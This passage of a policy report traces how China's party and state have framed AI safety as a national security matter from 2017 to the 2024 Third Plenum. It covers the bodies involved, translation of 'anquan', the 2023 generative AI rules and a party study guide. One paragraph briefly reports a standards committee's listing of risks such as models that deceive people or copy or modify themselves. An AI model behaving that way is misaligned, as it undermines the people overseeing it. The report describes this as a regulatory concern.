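# AI safety in China's national security system since the 2024 Third Plenum

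## What China means by national security, and which bodies handle it

The Chinese Communist Party handles the risks of artificial intelligence as part of national security, a term that in China covers far more than armies, borders and spies. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior officials, met in Beijing for its Third Plenum, the session that traditionally sets the course of reform. The resolution it adopted is 50 pages long and contains 300 reform measures due by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. The resolution's only line on AI risk is a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (CPC Central Committee, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定*, 2024, official English translation).

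The Third Plenum's line on AI safety includes no agency and no definition of the danger. The main clue to its meaning is its placement in the chapter on modernizing the national security system. Chinese officials use "national security" more broadly than is usual in English. They apply it to grain harvests, local government debt and factory accidents, and they put the party's hold on power ahead of all other interests. The line's placement therefore does not necessarily mean that it concerns military AI or foreign hackers.

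### The comprehensive national security concept

Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, announced the doctrine on 15 April 2014. Its Chinese name, *zongti guojia anquan guan*, has several English translations, including "comprehensive national security concept", "holistic approach to national security" and "overall national security outlook". The fullest official account is *China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper that the Chinese government's State Council Information Office issued in May 2025. Yohei Goto, of the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, describes it in *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (2025) as the first public document of its kind. Goto finds little in it that Xi and other officials had not already said, which makes it a good guide to the settled official view.

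Before 2014, national security had a narrow legal meaning in China. The first National Security Law, passed in 1993, mainly covered the duties of the state security organs, especially catching spies. Legislators moved that material into a Counter-Espionage Law in November 2014. The following July, the National People's Congress Standing Committee passed a much broader security law, the *中华人民共和国国家安全法* (2015), with 84 articles and tasks in 11 fields. Much more legislation followed. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article in the party journal *Qiushi*, state security minister Chen Yixin counted more than 20 specialized security laws and over 110 other laws and regulations with security clauses.

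The doctrine has a fixed formula that officials repeat almost word for word. A 2022 Chinese commentary, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the 2014 version. The people's security is the purpose, political security is the root and economic security is the base. Military, cultural and social security are the guarantees, and international security is a support. By the 2025 white paper, the party had added science and technology to the guarantees. The rest of the formula is a set of pairs that officials must balance, such as external and internal security, or traditional threats like war and non-traditional ones like epidemics.

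The State Council Information Office defines the core of political security as the security of state power and of the political system, which for China means keeping the Communist Party in government and the socialist system in place. Chen calls political security the lifeline of national security. The white paper argues that without party rule the country would fall apart and the people's long-term interests would be lost. In this view, the party, the people and the country form a single whole, so the people's security and the party's security cannot conflict. The white paper offers no evidence for this premise, but it explains how the people's security can be the "purpose" while political security still comes first.

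Political security also extends to every other field, because the white paper instructs officials to stop non-political risks from becoming political and to keep risks from spreading between fields. A fake video of a bank failure, for example, is a financial problem and perhaps a policing one, but under this instruction officials must also consider whether it could turn people against the government. The same question applies to any AI risk that affects public opinion, employment or social order, and less directly to a purely technical fault in a model.

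AI was added to the list of national security fields some years after the doctrine began. The 2015 law covers 11 fields, including political, territorial, military, cultural and technological security, but not AI. On 18 November 2021 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, reviewed a National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025. According to *中共中央政治局召开会议* (2021), a Chinese report by the state news agency Xinhua, the meeting called for faster progress in governing biological, network, data and AI security. Xinhua's English report, *CPC leadership reviews documents on national security strategy* (2021), mentions only "other emerging areas". The strategy remains unpublished, as Goto points out. Earlier party texts may also have named AI.

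The Politburo's four areas were places where governance had to improve. The white paper of May 2025 instead lists everything that counts as national security. Its 20 entries start with politics, the military and territory, pass through finance, food and culture to outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions, and end with AI and data. The white paper adds that the scope will keep changing as the country develops. It also describes AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as a double-edged sword whose risks are hard to predict and may reshape the global security landscape.

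China's national security doctrine covers 20 open-ended fields. The State Council Information Office denies that China is overstretching the concept or seeking absolute security, but most outside readers see it differently. In *Steady as Xi goes*, an Australia-China Relations Institute commentary on the Third Plenum, Michael Clarke and Jade Guan wrote that China was continuing to turn major policy areas into security questions to serve the party's own political security. Commenting on an earlier Politburo session on the doctrine, the newsletter Pekingnology wrote that "NatSec is everywhere". These readings fit the official text better than the denial does. However, a field's place on the list shows only that officials regard it as a security matter, and tells us little about how much attention it gets or which of its dangers they have in mind.

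### Development and security

The other half of the doctrine pairs development with security. The white paper compares the two to the wings of a bird and the wheels of a cart. Development gives the state the means to protect itself, and security gives the economy the conditions to grow. The party made the pairing central to economic policy in October 2020, when the Central Committee added coordinating development and security to the guiding thinking for the 2021–2025 five-year plan and gave it its own chapter. According to the commentary that CSIS translated, neither had been done before.

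Official slogans reflect a shift in the balance between development and security. "Development is the hard truth" was the best-known line of Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy after 1978. In February 2025 Xi told party committees and governments at every level that security is a hard truth too. But a heading in the Chinese text of the white paper states that failure to develop is the greatest insecurity, which the official English softens to "stagnation leads to insecurity".

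For AI, this means that falling behind is itself a security risk. The white paper treats AI both as a field to invest in and as one to regulate. A passage on technological self-reliance includes it among the fields for early investment, next to the campaign to master technologies that foreign suppliers can cut off. A passage on emerging fields reports that China has built a system to supervise and assess AI on the principle of giving development and security equal weight. Clarke and Guan make a similar point about Xi's economic programme as a whole. They argue that he treats growth and political control as conditions of each other, and that observers who expect him to choose between them have misread him.

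So a Chinese call for AI oversight is not by itself a call to slow AI down. The pairing also doesn't settle what officials should do when the two goals conflict, for example when a capable and profitable model fails a safety test. The white paper's phrase for such cases is "dynamic balance", which leaves the decision to the officials involved. The one clear exception is political security, which the party has ranked first without pairing it with growth.

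### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI usually separate the two. They use "AI safety" for unintended harm, such as from a system that gives dangerous medical advice or one that its operators can no longer direct or stop. "AI security" covers threats from people who steal a model, tamper with it, or use it to attack a power grid or a government. The usage is loose, and some dangers fall under both terms, but people associate the two with different experts and agencies.

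Chinese uses the same phrase, *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), for both "AI safety" and "AI security", so the English wording depends on the translator. The plenum's official English translation refers to the "safety" of artificial intelligence, which might suggest product testing and runaway systems. Bloomberg (2024) reported the same line as a plan for an "AI security supervision system", which sounds closer to counter-espionage. The English version of the 2025 white paper translates the phrase as "AI safety and security".

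The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and the original text does not always make clear which is meant. CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025) translates the official report on a Politburo meeting of 28 February 2025, at which Xi asked for more work on production safety, food and drug safety, cybersecurity and "artificial intelligence security". The English switches from "safety" to "security" halfway through the list, but the Chinese uses *anquan* for every item. Either word is defensible for AI. "Security" fits with cybersecurity, the item just before it, which suggests hostile attacks. "Safety" fits with the wider subject of the sentence, which is public safety, and with the earlier items, which concern accidents and unsafe food and medicine.

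The official translators face the same problem throughout the doctrine, because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". In one sentence of the white paper, they translate the people's *anquan* as "safety" and political *anquan* as "security". For biology and nuclear power, they use both words. Goto faces a similar problem in Japanese, which has a separate compound for security in the sense of defence and diplomacy. He uses that compound for security in general and uses 安全 by itself when reporting what Chinese documents say.

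China's national security doctrine covers both food poisoning and foreign subversion, so officials have little need to separate safety from security. Their use of one word, *anquan*, for both doesn't mean that they are confused or hiding one meaning behind the other. Readers cannot tell from the word alone whether a Chinese text is about accidents, enemies or both, but the surrounding examples sometimes make it clear. Where they don't, "safety and security" is the most accurate translation.

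### The party bodies and the ministries

China has two parallel hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state. The Party makes the major decisions through its own committees and commissions. The State Council, the cabinet under the premier, runs the ministries that carry them out. Party bodies outrank state ones, and each ministry also has a party committee or party group inside it, usually led by the minister. The table shows where the main bodies sit in these hierarchies and what each does about AI.

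| Body | Formal status | Answers to | Part in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo | Party | Central Committee | Sets the general line; holds study sessions on AI |
| Central National Security Commission | Party | Politburo and its Standing Committee | Coordinates security policy across fields, including AI |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | State ministry | State Council, under party leadership | Counter-espionage; public warnings about AI |
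| Ministry of Public Security | State ministry | State Council, under party leadership | Policing of crimes that use AI; joint author of some AI rules |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Office of a party commission, with a second title as a state agency | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Lead regulator of AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | State ministry | State Council | AI industry policy and industrial standards |
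| Ministry of Science and Technology | State ministry that also serves a party commission | State Council and the Central Science and Technology Commission | Research programmes and research ethics |
| National Development and Reform Commission | State body with the rank of a ministry | State Council | Economic plans, investment and computing infrastructure |

The Politburo has about two dozen members, and a smaller inner group, the Standing Committee, handles business between Politburo meetings. The Politburo does not regulate anything itself. It makes its wishes known partly through study sessions, where an outside expert lectures the members on a single topic, they discuss it, and Xi gives a speech that the official media report. Li Yan, a law professor from Chongqing, lectured at the February 2025 session. CSIS treats the choice of topic as a signal of what the leadership thinks is important.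 That is a fair reading, though choosing a topic does not order any particular agency to act.

The Central National Security Commission is the body most closely tied to the doctrine, which Xi unveiled at the commission's first meeting. The party decided to create the commission in November 2013, at an earlier Third Plenum (each Central Committee holds its own). Xi's explanation at the time appears in Lanzhou University's *学习参考* (2025), a reader for the university's party study groups. He argued that China faced pressure on its sovereignty from abroad and on political security and social stability at home, that the existing security machinery was inadequate, and that the country needed a strong platform to coordinate security work.

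Xi chairs the commission, which coordinates national security work but does not license AI products or write technical standards. Much of its work is not public. Its General Office and the party's Propaganda Department compiled the official study guide to the doctrine in 2022. According to Chen, the party has written rules on who leads national security work and who carries it out, including a set that makes party committees and party groups responsible for it. Ministries have party groups too, so they receive national security duties through the party as well as through State Council orders.

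The MSS is China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency. It is a ministry of the State Council, with the same formal standing as the ministries for industry or science. Foreign commentary often places it with "the party's security apparatus", which is right in the sense that it works under close party direction. The Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, a party body, oversees it along with the police, the prosecutors and the courts. Chen heads both the ministry and the party committee inside it.

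For most of its history, the MSS kept out of public view. In 2023 it began to address the public on WeChat. In *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, Purbrick (2025) counted 269 posts published in 2025 as of November. Purbrick traces the campaign to the comprehensive national security concept and sees the party's political security as its constant theme. The ministry may also have some influence on the theory behind the concept. A research centre for the concept opened in April 2021 with the Propaganda Department's approval, and its secretariat is at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign researchers generally link to the MSS.

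English readers easily confuse the MSS with the Ministry of Public Security, which is the national police. The police investigate fraud, including fraud that uses cloned voices and faces, and enforce much of the law on computer crime. They also run a long-standing scheme that grades information systems by importance and sets protection requirements for each grade. The two ministries are only roughly divided between policing at home and spying abroad. Goto notes that the police ministry also conducts covert activities overseas, based on the same doctrine.

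The CAC is the hardest of these bodies to classify. Companies deal with it as a government regulator that issues rules, takes filings on algorithms and chatbots, and can order a service to change or close. It is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a party commission that Xi chairs. Chinese officials describe the arrangement as one institution with two nameplates, and since 2018 the State Council's own directory has listed the CAC among the bodies directly under the Central Committee. The agency that does most of China's everyday AI regulation is therefore a party organ, while the spy agency is a ministry. Sorting the bodies by formal status doesn't settle whether "the party" or "the ministries" handle AI. This matters for the later dispute over who is finally responsible for AI risk, because writers on both sides use those labels.

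The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises telecommunications and manufacturing, promotes the use of AI in factories and organizes industrial standards. The National Development and Reform Commission is a government planning agency, not a party commission as its name might suggest. It drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments such as data centres. Both signed the 2023 interim rules on generative AI, along with the CAC, the police, the science ministry and two other agencies.

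The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has led the writing of ethics review rules for scientific projects, including some rules that apply to AI. It too was a conventional ministry until March 2023, when the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct science policy. The party gave the commission's office work to the ministry instead of building a new office. The ministry remains part of the State Council, but its staff now also prepare the commission's decisions and follow up on them.

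## How AI entered party security documents, 2017 to early 2024

China's leaders first treated AI as an industry to build. On 20 July 2017 the State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2023 the party's national security commission mentioned AI and political security in the same sentence, and regulators began to require security assessments for chatbots that could sway public opinion.

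### The 2017 plan

In its AI plan, the State Council wanted China's core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It brought up national security early in the plan, mostly as a reason to move faster, arguing that other major countries were using AI to strengthen their own security and that China had to take the initiative. It also wanted AI for domestic security, including biometric identification for the police, early warning of natural disasters, and systems that track the psychology of groups so that officials can keep society stable.

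The State Council gave less space to the dangers of AI. In the English translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*, it promises to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". It was worried about AI's effects on jobs, the law, privacy, international relations, economic security and social stability. It came closest to discussing loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer direct or stop, when it mentioned "robot alienation" as a problem for countries to study together, but it did not explain the phrase.

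One heading in the plan reads "Establish an AI security supervision and evaluation system", which is very close to what the Third Plenum called for seven years later. Under it, the State Council asked for research on how AI affects national security and state secrets, an early warning mechanism, product testing, and supervision of both the design and the use of algorithms. It wanted officials to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The heading is fourth of six supporting measures, between technical standards and worker training, so the idea of an AI oversight system started out as a minor part of an industrial policy.

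The plan did not bind companies. The State Council's notice, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), instructs provincial governments and central ministries to carry it out. The office in charge of that work set up an expert committee on AI governance, which published eight principles in June 2019, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). These were also guidance rather than law. One principle is that AI should be safe and controllable (安全可控), and others include fairness, privacy and shared responsibility.

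### From technology risk to a field of its own

The Politburo held a study session on AI in October 2018. On 21 January 2019, Xi spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School about the major risks facing China in seven areas, from politics and ideology to the management of the party itself. He put AI under science and technology. According to Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks* (2019), he called technology security an important part of national security and asked for an early warning system for it. He also asked for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving cars, drones and service robots.

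Xi was therefore speaking of AI as a national security matter almost three years before the Politburo reviewed its National Security Strategy in November 2021. But most of what he said about technology in 2019 was about weak research institutions and wasted resources. His remarks on political security were about the internet and the education of young people, and the official summary does not connect them with AI.

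By 2021 AI security was a separate item, but it came well down a long list in the readout of that November's Politburo meeting, translated in full in Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021). The list begins with the security of the regime, and AI security shares a sentence with the control of COVID-19. The Politburo asked for better governance of AI but described no danger from it.

### ChatGPT and the party meetings of spring 2023

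OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was not available to users in China, but Baidu, Alibaba, NetEase and SenseTime soon launched similar products. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules that would have made developers submit such products for a security assessment before release. *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* (South China Morning Post, 2023) reported that the rules were meant to stop chatbots from producing subversive, violent or pornographic content. You Chuanman, a regulation scholar in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that the difficulty was consumers' access to uncensored information, and that regulators were under pressure to show they were responding to new problems.

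The Politburo addressed AI on 28 April 2023, at a meeting on the economy. The official summary of the meeting has one sentence on AI, which follows electric cars and charging stations in a paragraph about modernizing industry. In the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the sentence begins "Importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence". In the rest of the sentence, the Politburo calls for an environment that helps innovation and for "remaining on high alert against risks".

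The last part is milder in Chinese than in the official English translation. Fynn Heide of the Centre for the Governance of AI translates it as "importance should be attached to risk prevention" in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (2023). The Politburo used the same verb, *zhongshi* (重视), for developing the technology and for guarding against its risks.

The Politburo's term for the technology, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is also ambiguous. It can mean artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks, or general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Heide notes that the state-run *Economic Daily* explained the term as a system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. That could describe either one. Given the industrial setting, the leaders may only have meant that China should catch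 up with ChatGPT.

The sentence led to no binding national rule, but Beijing's city government followed it within weeks with two documents on general AI, mainly about subsidized computing power, shared training data and research. They also propose independent testing of models, security assessments for models able to influence the public on a large scale, and research on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people want. Heide reads the documents as a real policy shift towards the kind of AI that Western companies were building.

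The Central National Security Commission met on 30 May 2023 for the first time since the party congress of the previous October. It discussed preparing for worst-case scenarios and "dangerous storms". Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) reports that the meeting called for efforts to protect political security and "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists five tasks for national security officials. Political security is first, and networks, data and AI are together second.

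Heide translates the same phrase as a call for "AI safety governance". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", but the other items on the list suggest it means security here, as in protecting the state, its networks and its data. The Commission did not specify which risks it meant.

The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reported the meeting as a party warning about the risks of advances in AI, which is a strong reading of half a sentence in the readout. The setting was new, however. In April the party had treated AI as a growth industry with risks, and a month later its main security body placed AI next to its own first priority. The readout names two adopted documents, one on an early warning system for national security risks and one on public education about security. Neither is specifically about AI, and the Commission published no instruction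 to AI companies.

### The measures on generative AI

Binding rules came from the CAC in the Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). According to the Chinese order that issued them, the CAC approved the rules on 23 May, a week before the Commission met. The public record doesn't support the idea that the meeting produced the rules, although the CAC could have known what the Commission was going to discuss. Seven agencies issued the rules, which took effect on 15 August. The Ministry of State Security was not one of them, though its own public warnings about AI also began in 2023.

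The first article of the measures lists national security as one of their purposes, and the third gives development and security equal weight. Under the fourth, companies must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their chatbots from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines social stability. The same article bans discrimination and requires respect for privacy and intellectual property.

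Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. Officials can ask for details of the training data and the algorithm, and can suspend a service in serious cases. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it.

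The final text was softer than the April draft. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) point out in *平衡与发展* that the CAC acted on public comments and exempted research and internal company use. They see this as a large relief for developers, and for firms that only wanted AI tools for their own staff. The exemptions also let a company train a very powerful model outside the measures, as long as it did not offer the model to the public in mainland China.

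That exemption makes sense if the main worry is what the public might read. The scholars Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang likewise conclude that the measures are particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. The measures contain no specific test for whether a model would deceive its developers or help someone build a weapon. But in the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, suggested that regulators could add questions about biological weapons to the self-assessments that companies already file.

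### Human control in China's diplomacy

China's diplomats were meanwhile developing a broader view of AI risk. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, which the Chinese government released in February 2023, called for international work to prevent "potential security risks" from AI and other new technologies. It mentioned earlier Chinese position papers on military AI and on ethics, but did not go into detail.

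Xi announced a fuller proposal on 18 October 2023, in a speech to foreign leaders at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks organizations that develop AI to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also proposes testing systems according to their level of risk and making them easier to explain, monitor and trace. These provisions address loss of control much more directly than anything in the generative AI measures.

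The Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system, which extends the party's concern with political security to foreign policy. It objects to "exclusive groups" and to barriers in the AI supply chain. The United States had by then restricted sales of advanced computing chips to China, so this objection was about access to technology as well as safety.

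These were all proposals to other governments. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, sent the text to the Secretary-General on 23 October and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly, but circulation did not make it binding. In November, CAC official Gao Lin suggested that the text should guide how China writes technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

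Senior officials continued to use similar language. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) records that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke about human control at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where China signed the joint declaration. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang discussed "red lines" that AI must not cross. Foreign Minister Wang Yi included human control in his definition of AI safety that spring. These officials were speaking largely to foreign audiences, and China had no rule requiring developers to show they could keep a model under control.

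### Why the change came in 2023

Xi and the Politburo had already named AI as a security matter in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but ChatGPT helps explain why regulators moved so quickly in 2023 and why they started with chatbots. Chatbots are hard to censor in advance because they write a new answer for every user, and Chinese companies were racing to release them. Fear of uncontrolled content is the motive with the most evidence, because the CAC wrote it into the rules.

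The influence of Chinese scientists is harder to establish. Concordia AI counted about six Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in the seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month in the following half-year. By early 2024 Chinese experts were discussing existential risk, minimum funding for safety research and the possible misuse of AI in biology. Most of this growth came after the party meetings of spring 2023, so it does little to explain them. It may help explain the later talk of red lines and human control, but Concordia AI does not show that the scientists' warnings changed what the leaders said.

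These concerns had not spread very far either. Concordia AI found that several industry associations had set up projects on AI safety and security, but the projects dealt mainly with content and data.

### What was missing in early 2024

China still had no general AI law. Its binding rules covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic media such as deepfakes, and generative AI services, alongside older laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. In China Daily's *Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front* (2024), Zhu Wei, a law scholar in Beijing, compared this arrangement to a tool kit. Another Chinese academic in the article argued that it was more flexible and left companies more room to innovate.

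The government announced plans for an AI law in June 2023, but the detailed versions in circulation were unofficial and had no legal force. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote one, and the law professor Zhang Linghan led the drafting of another. According to Ng, both would put special requirements on AI systems above a certain size and exempt some open-source AI. Concordia AI also found that the expert drafts included provisions on aligning artificial general intelligence with human values.

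Technical guidance had gone a little further by February 2024, when TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a document on how companies should assess generative AI services. According to Ng, the committee advised companies to watch for long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The document set no concrete tests for these risks.

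China also had no overall system for AI safety under any official name. The State Council had asked for one in 2017 and given the country until 2025 to establish its first AI laws and develop the ability to assess and control AI's security risks.

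## What the Third Plenum decided about AI in July 2024

In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise the safety of AI, much as the State Council had in 2017. This time the request came from the party's leadership, as part of its main reform programme, and had a deadline of 2029. It was half a sentence long, and analysts spent the following months trying to work out what it covered.

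### The two passages

ChinaTalk's digest of the resolution lists four mentions of AI. In the first two, the Central Committee includes AI among the strategic industries it wants to promote and proposes cooperation on AI under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. The other two, in separate chapters, are about managing AI. The table gives these two in Chinese and in the official English version of the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024).

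| | AI safety | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 |
| Official English | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" |
| Chapter | XIII, the national security system | X, the cultural sector |
| Item | 51, public security governance | 40, cyberspace governance |
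| Other subjects in the item | Emergency response, disaster relief, workplace safety, food and drug safety, biosafety and biosecurity, cybersecurity | Online content, public opinion, law-based governance of the internet, protection of minors |

Item 51 is a single paragraph that covers major emergencies and disaster relief, then workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological risks, and ends with a sentence on both cybersecurity and AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) therefore groups AI safety with natural disasters, cyberattacks and biological threats, as a matter of both national security and public safety. That grouping is accurate, but it leaves out the more ordinary risks in the paragraph, such as workplace accidents and food safety. Factory and food inspectors spend most of their time on harms that are small, frequent and well understood.

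The item's English title can mislead, because "public security" in China usually means the police. The Chinese term, *gonggong anquan* (公共安全), is closer to "public safety". The next item, 52, covers organized crime and public order.

The drafters put AI in item 51, with things that can injure people in China and that the state has to prepare for, such as floods, factory explosions and contaminated medicine. They could have put it elsewhere. Item 53 deals with foreign sanctions, interference and Chinese interests abroad, and the chapter on the economy deals with reliance on foreign chips. The chapter on innovation calls for a system to monitor, warn of and respond to science and technology security risks. Geopolitechs' *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary* gives that line in Chinese and English. Science and technology would have been the obvious choice, since Xi had put AI there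 in his 2019 speech on major risks.

The placement does not show whether *anquan* here means safety or security, because disaster relief and workplace safety are about accidents, while cybersecurity is largely about attackers.

Item 40 is about running the internet. The Central Committee wants officials to manage news media and online public opinion together, and to combine the production of online content with its control. The line on generative AI appears among these instructions, in a chapter that also covers ideological work and the arts. This placement fits the concern about chatbot output that shaped the 2023 rules.

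The Central Committee also used different verbs, *wanshan* (完善), "improve", for generative AI and *jianli* (建立), "establish", for AI safety. "Improve" implies that something already existed, and by then China had the 2023 measures. The committee promised to improve, refine or strengthen everything else in item 51, so AI supervision is the only part that it treated as new.

### Competing translations

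The CPC's Institute of Party History and Literature produced the official English version of the Central Committee's text. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, translates its AI safety clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

The two versions differ most in how they translate *jianguan* (监管), the ordinary Chinese word for what a banking or food regulator does. "Oversight" is weaker, because an overseer may only watch and report. "Supervision and regulation" makes it clearer that officials could set requirements and enforce them. The official version also uses the plural "systems", but Chinese nouns don't normally show number, so the original could mean one scheme or several.

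*Zhidu* (制度), the last word of the phrase, means a set of rules and arrangements, not necessarily an organization. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, the English title of a 2025 paper by Zhang and Li, two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, could suggest a plan for a new agency, but the Chinese phrase does not call for one.

Translators also disagree about whether to render *anquan* as "safety" or "security", sometimes within a single text. Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a CSIS translation of a party study guide, uses "AI safety" in the heading of one answer and "AI security" in its first sentence for the same Chinese words. Concordia AI points out that the party's translators chose "safety" for the resolution after some earlier documents had appeared in English with "security". Their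 choice is evidence, though weak, of what the drafters meant, because they work for the party and knew how foreign readers would take the word.

### What a plenum resolution does

A plenum resolution is an instruction to the party. It has no legal force of its own and binds no one outside the party until the National People's Congress or a regulator turns it into rules. ChinaTalk calls the July 2024 resolution abstract and aspirational, with priorities rather than specific targets. Third plenums usually concentrate on economic reform, according to the China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee* (2024), a University of Sydney briefing. National security takes up only four of this resolution's 60 items.

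The resolution is binding within the party. The Central Committee set 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, as the deadline for completing all the resolution's reforms. It made party committees and party groups at every level, including those inside the ministries, responsible for carrying them out. Officials must draw up timetables, put a department in charge of each reform and define its duties. The leadership will inspect progress on the major reforms.

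Xi soon chaired a meeting of the CPC Central Committee's commission for deepening reform to discuss how to organize this work. By 10 September, the party committee of Fujian province had made its own decision on applying the plenum's programme there.

The Central Committee did not assign AI safety to a particular department. It named few departments for other reforms either, so the omission may mean little. But Sheehan reported that several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI governance, and that creating a new body would take considerable bargaining. The Central Committee also did not describe what a finished system would contain, so the government could easily claim to have met the 2029 deadline, and that claim would be hard to check.

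The Central Committee asked for laws on the private sector, ethnic solidarity and transnational corruption, and for an environmental code, but not for an AI law. An AI law would still have fitted the programme, because the Committee wanted, in principle, every major reform to have a solid legal basis and successful reforms to become law in good time. The timing was uncertain. Concordia AI records that the State Council described an AI law as "under preparation" in May 2024. In July, however, an official of the legislature signalled that lawmakers would move in small steps and apply existing rules flexibly. In early 2025 Concordia AI was sure that officials would carry out the plenum's provision on AI safety, but could not say whether this would speed up the law or change any institutions.

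### The official study guide

On 24 July, six days after the plenum closed, three publishers released five books of plenum documents and study materials, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024). Two of the publishers, Study Press and the Party Building Books Publishing House, compiled the *100 Questions*. Study Press belongs to the party's Propaganda Department and, as Interpret: China notes, mostly produces study materials for officials. The Party Building Books Publishing House is affiliated with the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers.

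Question 97 is why China needs a system to regulate AI safety. The compilers give three reasons, the first of which is how fast the technology is developing. They write that large models and generative AI have made breakthroughs, and that AI may change the structure of employment, strain the law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. They want stronger regulation, "forward-looking prevention" and as little risk as possible.

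The list of dangers repeats the State Council's 2017 plan almost word for word, and the language about prevention comes from the same passage. Ng accurately quotes the guide's emphasis on looking ahead and minimizing risk, and cites it as a sign of the leaders' concern, but the party had been using those phrases since well before ChatGPT.

The compilers' next reason, which is economic, contains more new material. They tell officials to draw lessons from the human habit of "development first, governance later" and to give up growth that sacrifices safety. They ask regulators to look for loopholes and blind spots in each "disruptive innovation" and to deal with them promptly. They also call AI an important engine of high-quality development, so they are arguing for regulating the industry as it grows and do not suggest slowing its growth.

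The compilers' last reason is diplomatic. They mention American AI standards, European Union regulation and Britain's AI summit, and want China to take part in global governance and lead it. They oppose "walled gardens", meaning foreign limits on access to technology.

The compilers don't mention weapons, self-copying models or AI that escapes human control. Social stability is among their concerns, but they don't mention politically sensitive chatbot answers either. They do repeat Xi's demand that AI be "safe, reliable, and controllable", though this may not refer to loss of control. Sheehan cautions that when senior leaders used the phrase in earlier years, the context suggested national security and China's sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems.

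The guide's authority depends partly on who wrote it. Ng describes the official study materials as co-edited by Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee. Interpret: China credits the *100 Questions* to teams at the two publishing houses. The party also issued a separate book of essays by state councillors and ministers, which Interpret: China's *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee* describes. Accounts of the study materials can easily confuse the two books. It is safest to treat the *100 Questions* as an approved explanation for officials who have to study the resolution. It shows what the party was content for them to believe about the line, but it cannot add to their duties or settle what the Central Committee left vague.

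It is also inconsistent about AI's place in the security doctrine. Under question 97, it calls AI security an important part of the comprehensive national security concept, but the 16 fields of national security it lists under question 95, from politics to biology, do not include AI. The list is open-ended, so the two answers do not strictly contradict each other, but the omission suggests that AI's position was still unsettled ten months before the white paper gave it a place of its own.

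### Catastrophic risk

Some foreign specialists took the line as a sign that China's leaders had begun to worry about the most extreme dangers of AI. In a social media thread that ChinaTalk quoted, Sheehan called it "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached the top of the party. Ng considered it one of the strongest public signals of that concern.

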